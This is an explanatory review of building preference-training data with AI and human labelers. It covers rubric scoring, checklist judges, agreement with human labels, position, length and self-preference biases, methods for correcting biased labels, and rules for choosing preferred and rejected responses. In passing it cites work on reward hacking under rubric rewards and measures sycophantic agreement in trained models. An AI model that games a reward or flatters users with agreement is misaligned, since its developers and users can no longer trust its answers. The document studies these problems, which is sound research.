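Response A scores 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 and response B scores 3.7 / 5.3 = 0.70. A developer who made a pair from these scores would label B as preferred, even though B contains a chemical mistake and A doesn't. The developer can at least see from the rubric how this happened and correct it by raising the weight of the pitfall. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once marks are turned into a preference, they can't be recovered from it.

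The sign of a pitfall's weight has to match the item's wording. The published rubric for this question also lists numeric weights, with −1 for the pitfall. But the item is worded as a mistake the answer "must not" make, so applying the formula literally would take a point away from a response that avoided the mistake. The experiments use a positive weight, which avoids this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another consistent method, in which items with negative weights describe the fault itself.

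### Turning marks into a score

How a developer combines the scores can also decide which response wins. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares three ways of averaging a judge's scores on individual items, where a score of zero or more means the response satisfies the item. Suppose response A scores 4, −0.5 and −0.5 on three items, and response B scores 0.5 on each. A has the higher plain average, 1 against 0.5, even though it satisfies only one item and B satisfies all three.

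| Method | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Convert each score to yes (1) or no (0) | 0.33 | 1.00 | B |
| Convert each score to a probability with the sigmoid | 0.58 | 0.62 | B |

With raw scores, one pass with very high confidence can outweigh two failures. Yes-or-no marks prevent this but treat a narrow pass the same as a clear one.

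Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up separate marks, but the rating is harder to trace to individual criteria. They used the ratings as rewards and tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The scores below come from one set of experiments.

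| How the judge rated responses in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer alone, and a rubric written with the answer helped more than either. The weights seem less important. In another test, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. HealthBench grades by rubric, which may favor models trained on rubrics. But these models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than plain ratings.

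### Checklists compared with other labelers

Gunjal and colleagues made no pairs, but Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to label pairs for DPO. They took 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, four small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used these responses to list the ways a response could fail, wrote each one as a yes-or-no question, and rated its importance from 0 to 100.

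In early experiments, the trained policy sometimes gave an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added one item to every checklist to assess whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item. Each score was the average of 25 samples. If a program could check an item, such as whether the text contained a certain word, the researchers averaged the program's result, either 0 or 100, with Qwen's score. The response with the higher weighted average over all items became the preferred one. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.

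One example shows why the AI judge was combined with a checking program. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One response was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both responses 100. With the checklist, it gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0. The checking program passed both.

The researchers also labeled pairs with two reward models and with the same Qwen judge without a checklist. Without the checklist, the judge gave either one overall score or, as in UltraFeedback, ratings on four aspects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of labels. In the table, IFEval and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general conversation, with scores corrected for length or style.

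| Labeler | IFEval | InFoBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| Judge, four aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 37.1 | 48.4 |

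The checklist was the only labeler that improved all four results, and it did best on following instructions. The Skywork reward model did better on general conversation, so the paper's title overstates its results. A checklist drawn from the user's request can test whether a response did what the user asked, but it is less likely to cover everything that makes a conversation good.

Checklists were also slow to apply. Labeling took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Taking 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but progress on difficult or ambiguous requirements became less consistent.

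Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, found a much larger advantage for rubrics when they used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.7% over twelve benchmarks when trained with a newer Skywork reward model, and 66.7% when trained with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and applied by a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. The average rose to 69.3% when the model being trained also learned to write its own rubrics. The reward for a rubric depended on the gap between the judge's scores for a better and a worse response.

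Many of the rubrics listed the intermediate results that a correct solution should contain, so the small judge only had to look for them. The model that writes the rubric therefore has to solve the problem, and if it solves it wrongly, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong. The twelve benchmarks include mathematics, code and factual knowledge, where such specific checks are especially useful, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary conversation.

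### Where the criteria come from

A rubric can reward only what its author thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses that mention this get the same score, even if one also contains errors. The paper proposes comparing pairs of responses during training and adding new rubric items based on their differences.

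Researchers disagree about whether rubrics should be based on sample responses or on the prompt alone. Viswanathan and colleagues trained better models with checklists based on sample responses than with checklists written from the prompt alone. The average on IFEval was 78.6 with sample responses and 76.9 without them, slightly below the starting model's score. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that criteria taken from particular responses may not apply well to others. They trained one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge each response separately with the help of tools. Together, the two models agreed with preference labels more often, on average, than rubric-based models that compare two responses.

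Both results can be right, because Viswanathan and colleagues used a general model to write their checklists, while Liu and Wang trained a model specifically to write rubrics. Sample responses may mainly help a model that hasn't learned to predict what could go wrong. Liu and Wang also report a problem with judging rubrics by how well they predict preferences. Training the rubric-writing model further made its rubrics agree more with the preference labels but made them less faithful to the task, and better agreement didn't always produce a better policy.

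People can check automatic labels where mistakes would be serious. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal training wrote rubrics from reference answers, and a model or a fixed rule scored the responses. The team chose pairs with a clear but not trivial difference in score. An annotator then checked each pair against the rubric, and the team kept it only if the annotator agreed with the automatic label.

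Developers can also train the judge to apply rubrics more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a smaller judge to reproduce the median score that several stronger models give a response on each rubric item. Using the median limits the effect of one model's mistake, but not of a mistake that most of the models make.

### What laboratories report using

For Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, NVIDIA used a generative reward model that gave overall helpfulness scores and compared each response only with its neighbors in a circle. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), published three months later, describes using the same kind of model to compare every response to a prompt with every other. This takes more compute, but a response's score depends less on which responses would have been next to it in the circle.

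NVIDIA uses these judgments as rewards during reinforcement learning instead of storing them as preference pairs. The Allen Institute has used both approaches. It trained Olmo 3 partly on pairs chosen by a prompted judge, while *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model for long research tasks that learned from weighted rubrics written for each question.

The evidence for the industry as a whole is less direct. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria, which suggests that rubrics are in wide use. But a company can use the same rubric to test a finished model, reward a policy during training or label pairs, and the spending doesn't show how much goes to each use.

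## How AI labels differ from human labels

Researchers can compare AI labels with human labels by having an AI labeler judge pairs that people have already judged and counting how often both choose the same response. They can also train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then compare the two models. Counting matches takes much less work, but AI labels that match human labels less often sometimes train a model just as good as labels that match more often.

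### Agreement on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks. With the best prompt for each task, its labels matched human labels on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, 69.1% of pairs judged for helpfulness and 72.1% of pairs judged for harmlessness. Two smaller versions of PaLM 2 matched human labels on only 73.8% and 62.7% of the pairs of summaries.

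Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that 78% is a good result. But Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the annotator was confident, and such pairs are usually easier to agree on, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the human rate.

Human error also limits how often AI labels can agree with human labels. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each annotator misses it independently at the same rate. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, each must label about 85% of pairs correctly, because 0.854² + 0.146² is about 0.75. A perfect labeler would then match one annotator's labels only about 85% of the time.

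### Why agreement doesn't determine training value

Lee and colleagues trained summarization policies on three sets of labels. The table gives percentages. For the last column, people compared each policy's summaries with the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Labels matching people's | Reward model matching people's choices | Policy preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3 | 73 |
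| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0 | 74.2 | 71 |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7 | 66.4 | 68 |

The smallest AI labeler agreed with human labels 15 percentage points less often than the largest did, but the policy trained on its labels had a win rate only 3 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In another test, Lee and colleagues had a model label summaries with two different prompts. The labels matched human preferences 76.1% of the time with a short prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. Despite this small difference, people preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, even though the reward model trained on the first set predicted people's choices more accurately (77.9% vs. 74.2%).

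The agreement rate measures how often a labeler matches people, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose two labelers each match people on 80% of pairs. One gets a random fifth of the pairs wrong, while the other is wrong whenever the better response is the shorter one, which also happens in a fifth of the pairs. The random errors weaken the training signal but don't favor any particular kind of response. The errors against shorter responses train the policy to write more, and it can keep lengthening its answers for as long as training rewards this.

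### Models trained on each kind of label

The best-known direct comparison is still from Lee and colleagues in 2023. They used PaLM 2 Large to label the pairs and PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy. Three people then judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses. The policy trained on AI labels won 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue against the policy trained on human labels. After a correction for length, the figures were 47% and 50%.

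For harmlessness, people rated each response by itself. They judged 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the gap between the two trained policies. The dialogue data came from Bai and colleagues, whose workers often disagreed with the researchers.

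Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summarization policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same experiment. People had no clear preference between the two policies.

In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the result depended on the task. They trained policies with DPO on labels from either a general language model or humans. On Reddit summaries the scores were close, at 59.2 with AI labels and 60.2 with human labels. On HH-RLHF dialogues they were 49.2 with AI labels and 55.7 with human labels. The two studies' results agree on summaries but not on dialogue. The studies used different labelers, prompts and training methods, any of which could explain the difference.

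More recently, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a consistently biased labeler. It adjusted the judgments of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to favor longer summaries. The model's labels then matched trusted labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for people, 63.1% of the time. Haiku also compared the trained policies' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. It preferred the policy's summaries 71.8% of the time when 20% of the training labels were trusted, and 81.6% of the time when all of them were.

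PaLM 2 Extra-Small had almost the same agreement rate, 62.7%, but the policy trained on its labels finished 5 points behind the one trained on human labels, rather than 10. This is weak evidence that consistent errors do more damage than scattered ones, because the two experiments used different models, judges and opponents.

### Subjects that need specialists

In medicine, law or advanced science, agreement with ordinary annotators is a poor test of an AI labeler, because the labeler will appear wrong when it notices an error they missed. Its labels have to be compared with those of specialists, and there is little published evidence on how the two compare. Wang and colleagues, who hired specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference, wrote in 2025 that they knew of no evidence on how well language models could replace specialists.

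The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions a 2025 project that trained a model with GPT-4o's verdicts on whether medical answers were correct. Judging correctness is easier than choosing between two correct answers that differ in emphasis or caution. Lee and colleagues advise treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Models have improved greatly since that advice was written, so an AI labeler may now outperform many specialists at finding factual errors. Finding out whether it also shares their judgment would require comparing its labels with theirs on the same pairs.

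### Position

The order of the responses affects some AI labelers more than others. Lee and colleagues showed each labeler pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 Large did so on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 21% and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 56%.

The direction of the bias also varied. When PaLM 2 Large stuck to one position, it chose the first 94% of the time. The Small and Extra-Small versions chose the second in 91% and 99% of such cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on the content of the responses. If a model can't tell which response is better, even a slight tendency to answer "1" or "2" is enough to decide the label.

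Human labels seem to show much less position bias. In HelpSteer3-Preference, where preferences range from −3 for the first response to +3 for the second, the average is −0.003. The average for code is −0.128, which slightly favors the first response, but this could also occur if better models happened to appear first more often.

Averaging an AI labeler's judgments over both orders of the two responses doesn't make it better at telling which response is preferable. If its choice depends only on the order, a developer who converts the average to a plain win or loss gets a label with almost no information about which response is better.

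### Length

AI labelers and people both tend to choose longer responses. In the human evaluations by Lee and colleagues, the policy trained on AI labels beat the starting model 71% of the time on summaries, but only 59% after a correction for length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that LLM judges reward information, not length itself. They divide quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the response and usually grows with length. When they pasted each GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with unrelated detail lost too.

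They also asked GPT-4 to answer the 805 AlpacaEval questions concisely, in detail, or in a detailed, relevant and logical way. People and GPT-4 then compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. In a second version of the test, both answers in each pair had lengths in the same 200-word range. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Answers | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length | People, similar lengths | GPT-4, similar lengths |
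|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by about 50 points whether GPT-4 or people judged the answers, so GPT-4 did not favor long answers more than people did on these questions. The two could still disagree on individual cases, such as a question about whether a tweet was offensive, where GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words and people chose a much shorter one.

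The middle column uses AlpacaEval's statistical correction, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The correction differs by 2 to 10 points from people's votes on answers of similar length. GPT-4's direct judgments of such answers differ from those votes by only about 1 point, so comparing answers of similar length looks like the better method. Hu and colleagues criticize the correction for differing from people's votes by up to 24 points, but those votes came from comparisons of answers of unequal length, so they aren't a fair standard for a method that tries to remove the effect of length.

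Some of the improvement from preference training disappears when answers are compared with others of similar length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which had lengthened their answers by about 40%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points against answers of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points, so most of the improvement in both models was not due to length. Developers can also control for length in training data by removing pairs whose responses differ greatly in length.

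### Text like the labeler's own

A language model gives a high probability to text that resembles its own writing, and its judgments can favor such text for the same reason. The bias extends to text from other models that learned from its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected human-judged pairs in which one response came from a model they class as related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They compared how often GPT-4 chose the related model's response when people preferred the other one with how often it rejected that response when people preferred it. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher than the second.

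The effect on public rankings seems smaller. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, with LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. That version of GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher. With only four models, other differences between the rankings could easily produce gaps of that size.

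### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is an inflated score that a model receives because its judge is related to the model that produced its training data. The judge and the data generator may be the same model or members of one family, or one may have learned from the other. This is common because, as Lambert describes, developers use the same kind of prompted judge to label preferences and evaluate finished models.

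Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a separate copy of a base model, called a student, to imitate each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both judges. If judge A gives its own student a win rate of 60% and judge B gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%. Judge A's rate is 10 points above the average, which is 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for judge A and the corresponding percentage for judge B with its own student. The table gives the results for two base models.

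| Two judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no effect when paired with each other, but a low score doesn't prove that either judge is fair. Two judges biased toward the same style give similar win rates, which keeps the score near zero.

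The researchers used Mistral 7B to study the GPT-4o and Gemini combination further. The score was 19 to 22% when the generator had learned from the judge's output, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the generator, and 2.8% when the judge came from a more distant series in the same family. Mixing in other training data lowered the score gradually, with no clear point at which the effect vanished.

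The result most relevant to preference pairs comes from training with DPO, where the two generators only labeled pairs of responses. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the generators' text. Labels therefore transmit a judge's preferences much more weakly than text does. Even so, a model trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels may score higher than it should on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

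The judges mostly failed to identify which responses came from their own students, so recognition is unlikely to explain their preference for those responses. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a response was correct 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did differ in detectable ways.

### Formatting

To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' responses before judging. Each rewrite removed one kind of feature and kept the meaning. The judge was a newer Gemini model, so the starting scores differ slightly from those above.

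| Responses | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Distinctive wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing formatting cut the favoritism score by 7.7 points for GPT and Gemini and by 4.3 points for Llama and Gemini. Some of the drop for GPT and Gemini may come from the rewriting itself, since changing only the wording also lowered their score by 6.3 points. The experiment measures how formatting contributes to favoritism between related models, not how often an AI labeler would prefer a bulleted answer to the same answer in paragraphs.

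### Several labelers and better calibration

Using several labelers helps when their biases differ. PaLM 2 Large tended to favor the first response and the smaller versions the second, so combining their labels would partly cancel the position bias. Length bias is harder to correct this way. Hu and colleagues used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, so combining their scores would still favor detailed answers.

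Sampling one AI labeler repeatedly isn't equivalent to asking several different labelers either. When Lee and colleagues averaged PaLM 2 Large's preferences over 16 samples of its reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. Anthropic had found a small improvement from averaging five samples, so the effect depends on the labeler and the task.

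Li and colleagues also tried to reduce GPT-4's bias toward related models. Adding an instruction to the prompt left the 17.8-point gap almost unchanged, at 18.3, and asking for reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Measuring the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting GPT-4's scores to compensate lowered the gap to 7.3 points.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If AI labels are reliable on easy pairs, people need to judge only the rest. The difficulty is finding those pairs without already knowing the right answers. RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, does this in five steps:

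1. A general language model labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and a program ranks them by margin. A large margin means the reward model strongly agrees with the label. A negative margin means it would have chosen the other response.
4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people judge the doubtful pairs just above them.
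5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look reliable, then repeats the process.

RLTHF ranks labels by the margin a reward model gives them. The reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels share, so a label that contradicts those patterns gets a low margin and is more likely to be a mistake. On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, RLTHF made the labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting pairs did better than those trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the method also left out confusing pairs.

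This procedure is better at catching unusual errors than common ones. If the labeler nearly always prefers the longer response, the reward model learns that preference too. Pairs in which the longer response was wrongly preferred then get large margins, so annotators rarely see them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs with the largest margins, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. Having people also check some randomly chosen pairs would make them more likely to find such a bias.

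### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Researchers can also use human labels to measure an AI labeler's bias. Suppose an AI labeler chooses the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 similar pairs that people have also judged, the labeler chooses the longer response 68% of the time and people do so 58% of the time. The labeler's estimated bias is 10 points, so the corrected estimate of how often people would choose the longer response in the large set is 60%. Collecting another million AI labels would make the 70% figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

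Xia and colleagues apply this correction to the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{large set}) - \left[ L_{\text{AI}}(\text{small set}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{small set}) \right]$$

The subscript shows whose labels the loss uses. The part in brackets estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, the method gives more weight to pairs in the small set that resemble those in the large one.

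In the experiment with length-biased labels, the correction raised the win rate on summaries from 71.8% to 74.6%, a little over a quarter of the way to the 81.6% reached when all the labels were trusted. On dialogue, where the labeler favored text it was likely to write itself, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 59.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Haiku both supplied the trusted labels and judged the outputs. When GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, was the judge, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue.

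The correction has a cost of its own, because an estimate based on few human labels is imprecise. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that removing all the bias leaves random error that shrinks only with more human labels, however many AI labels there are. They therefore correct only part of the bias. With a very large supply of AI labels, the best share to correct is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

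Here $B$ is the size of the error AI labels introduce into a training step, $S$ is the variation in the human signal that the AI labels can't predict, and $n$ is the number of human labels in that step. If $B$ is 0.1 and $S$ is 1, the method should correct about 9% of the error with 10 human labels, half with 100 and 99% with 10,000.

Nobody knows $B$ and $S$ in advance, so the method estimates them during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier correction methods when human labels are scarce. In their largest test on preference pairs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, whose original labels come from GPT-4, not people.

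### Cost per label

Lee and colleagues estimated in September 2023 that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI estimate assumes GPT-4, a prompt of 830 tokens, 61 tokens of reasoning, and two calls, one for each order of the two summaries. The human estimate is based on Google Cloud's annotation price, about 11 cents per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totaling 304 words. Neither estimate includes the cost of setting up the process or training annotators.

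Both figures depend heavily on the work involved. An AI labeler that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each call would have cost about 29 cents per pair at the same prices. Human labels vary much more in cost, from about 13 cents for a quick judgment to about 67 dollars for a lawyer's.

At 2023 prices, human labels for 10,000 pairs would cost 6,700 dollars. If GPT-4 labeled every pair and people judged only the most doubtful 7%, the labels would cost about 1,070 dollars, plus the computing needed to find the doubtful pairs. If lawyers judged that 7% at about 67 dollars a pair, their labels would cost about 47,000 dollars, while the AI labels would still cost only 600. Nearly all the savings would then come from choosing carefully which pairs the lawyers judge.

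## Turning scores into preferred and rejected responses

Once an annotator or AI labeler has scored several responses to a prompt, the developer has to choose which of them to pair. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 9, response A scores 9, B scores 7, C and D both score 6, and E scores 2. These five responses form ten possible pairs, and the usual selection rules keep from one to nine of them.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Number |
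|---|---|---|
| Every pair without a tie | All except C with D | 9 |
| Best against worst | A over E | 1 |
| Best against a random other | A over B, C, D or E | 1 |
| Margin of at least 3 | A over C, D and E; B, C and D over E | 6 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the largest margin, 7 points, but leaves out B, C and D. Keeping every pair without a tie adds pairs such as B over C, where the one-point difference may just be noise in the scores. Requiring a minimum margin removes those pairs but keeps C over E, where the preferred response is mediocre. The preferred responses score an average of 9 under the two rules that always use A, and about 7.7 under the other two.

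### Many pairs from one ranking

If K responses all have different scores, they form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five responses and 36 for nine. These pairs aren't independent, because one wrong score can give several of them the wrong label.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, their instruction-following version of GPT-3, they put all the pairs from a ranking into the same training step and averaged the loss over them. A ranking of nine responses then counted as much as a ranking of four, even though it contains six times as many pairs. Keeping the pairs together also saved computation, because the reward model processed each response once instead of once per pair.

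Developers who use DPO often take just one pair per prompt. This avoids the repetition but makes the choice of pair matter a lot.

### Best against worst with hundreds of samples

A reward model can score as many responses as the policy can generate, but *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the best and worst responses does not keep improving results as the number of samples grows. The researchers started from four models: the official instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and versions of the two base models that the team had trained to imitate example conversations. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its best and worst answer to each prompt and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

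Increasing the number of samples per prompt from two to five raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 31.9% to 45.2%. Adding more samples raised it slightly further, then lowered it. The middle column of the table shows how far below the mean the lowest score would be, on average, if the scores were normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | Lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate (%) |
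|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0 |

None of the other three models improved steadily either.

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. For each prompt, they then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each using the same two positions in the score distribution for every prompt. They trained the four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

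The preferred response worked best when it was either the highest-scoring response or the one two standard deviations above the mean score, and the rejected response worked best at two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five samples. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. Still, none of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

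The researchers repeated the most informative pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives win rates in percent, and "SD" means standard deviation.

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
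| 1 SD above mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4 | – |

The rejected response's exact position in the score distribution matters less than the main result suggests. When the preferred response is the highest-scoring one, choosing a rejected response anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gives a win rate of 48 to 49%. Those differences are within the sampling error of up to about 1.8 points for a test with 805 questions. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response instead reduces the win rate by 7 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

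Xiao and colleagues attribute that weaker performance to overfitting. Training loss fell furthest on the best-against-worst pairs, but the win rate didn't rise. The lowest-scoring of several hundred samples is an outlier and may have a glaring defect. If so, the policy can learn to tell the two responses apart by that defect without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. The researchers also argue that a huge score difference leaves almost no training signal. But the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, so this argument is only suggestive.

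### The lowest of five as a shortcut

Estimating the mean and standard deviation of the scores for every prompt takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and preferring the highest-scoring of all the samples available. They describe this rejected response as an effective stand-in for a response scoring two standard deviations below the mean.

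If scores are normally distributed, the lowest-scoring of five samples is a poor stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. It averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls two or more below only about 11% of the time. The developer would need to take the lowest of about 27 samples to average two standard deviations below the mean.

The shortcut still worked. Win rates rose for all four models as the number of samples for the preferred response grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. In the results with 400 samples, training with a rejected response one standard deviation below the mean score worked nearly as well as training with one that was two standard deviations below. This suggests the shortcut worked because the rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the preferred one, not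 the worst of hundreds.

With five samples, the rules always pick the same response, because the lowest score is always the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean. The example scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.3, which puts that point at about 1.4, and E is the closest response.

It isn't clear that sampling hundreds of responses per prompt is worth the computation. Sampling 200 responses for each of 60,000 prompts means generating 12 million responses. With 400 samples per prompt, pairing the best response with one that scored two standard deviations below the mean gave a win rate of 49.1%. That is 3.9 points above the researchers' own result with five samples, but only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues had earlier reported for the same model by pairing the best of five samples with the worst.

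### Too little contrast in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues raised their benchmark average from 55.4 to 56.3 by adding responses from weak models to each set of candidates. Always using the worst response in the set as the rejected one raised the average further, to 57.4.

The final data included 125,000 of these judged pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and responses from a pool of 23 open models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The Allen Institute combined them with pairs made without a judge, and the combination did better still. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the judge-free pairs alone.

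The Olmo 3 result is compatible with that of Xiao and colleagues. Both teams found that pairs with too little contrast train a model poorly. They differ only on whether to reject the worst response, but the worst of several hundred samples from one model is much more extreme than the worst of a few responses from different models. Tülu 3 used four responses per prompt, and the lowest of four scores is on average only about one standard deviation below the mean.

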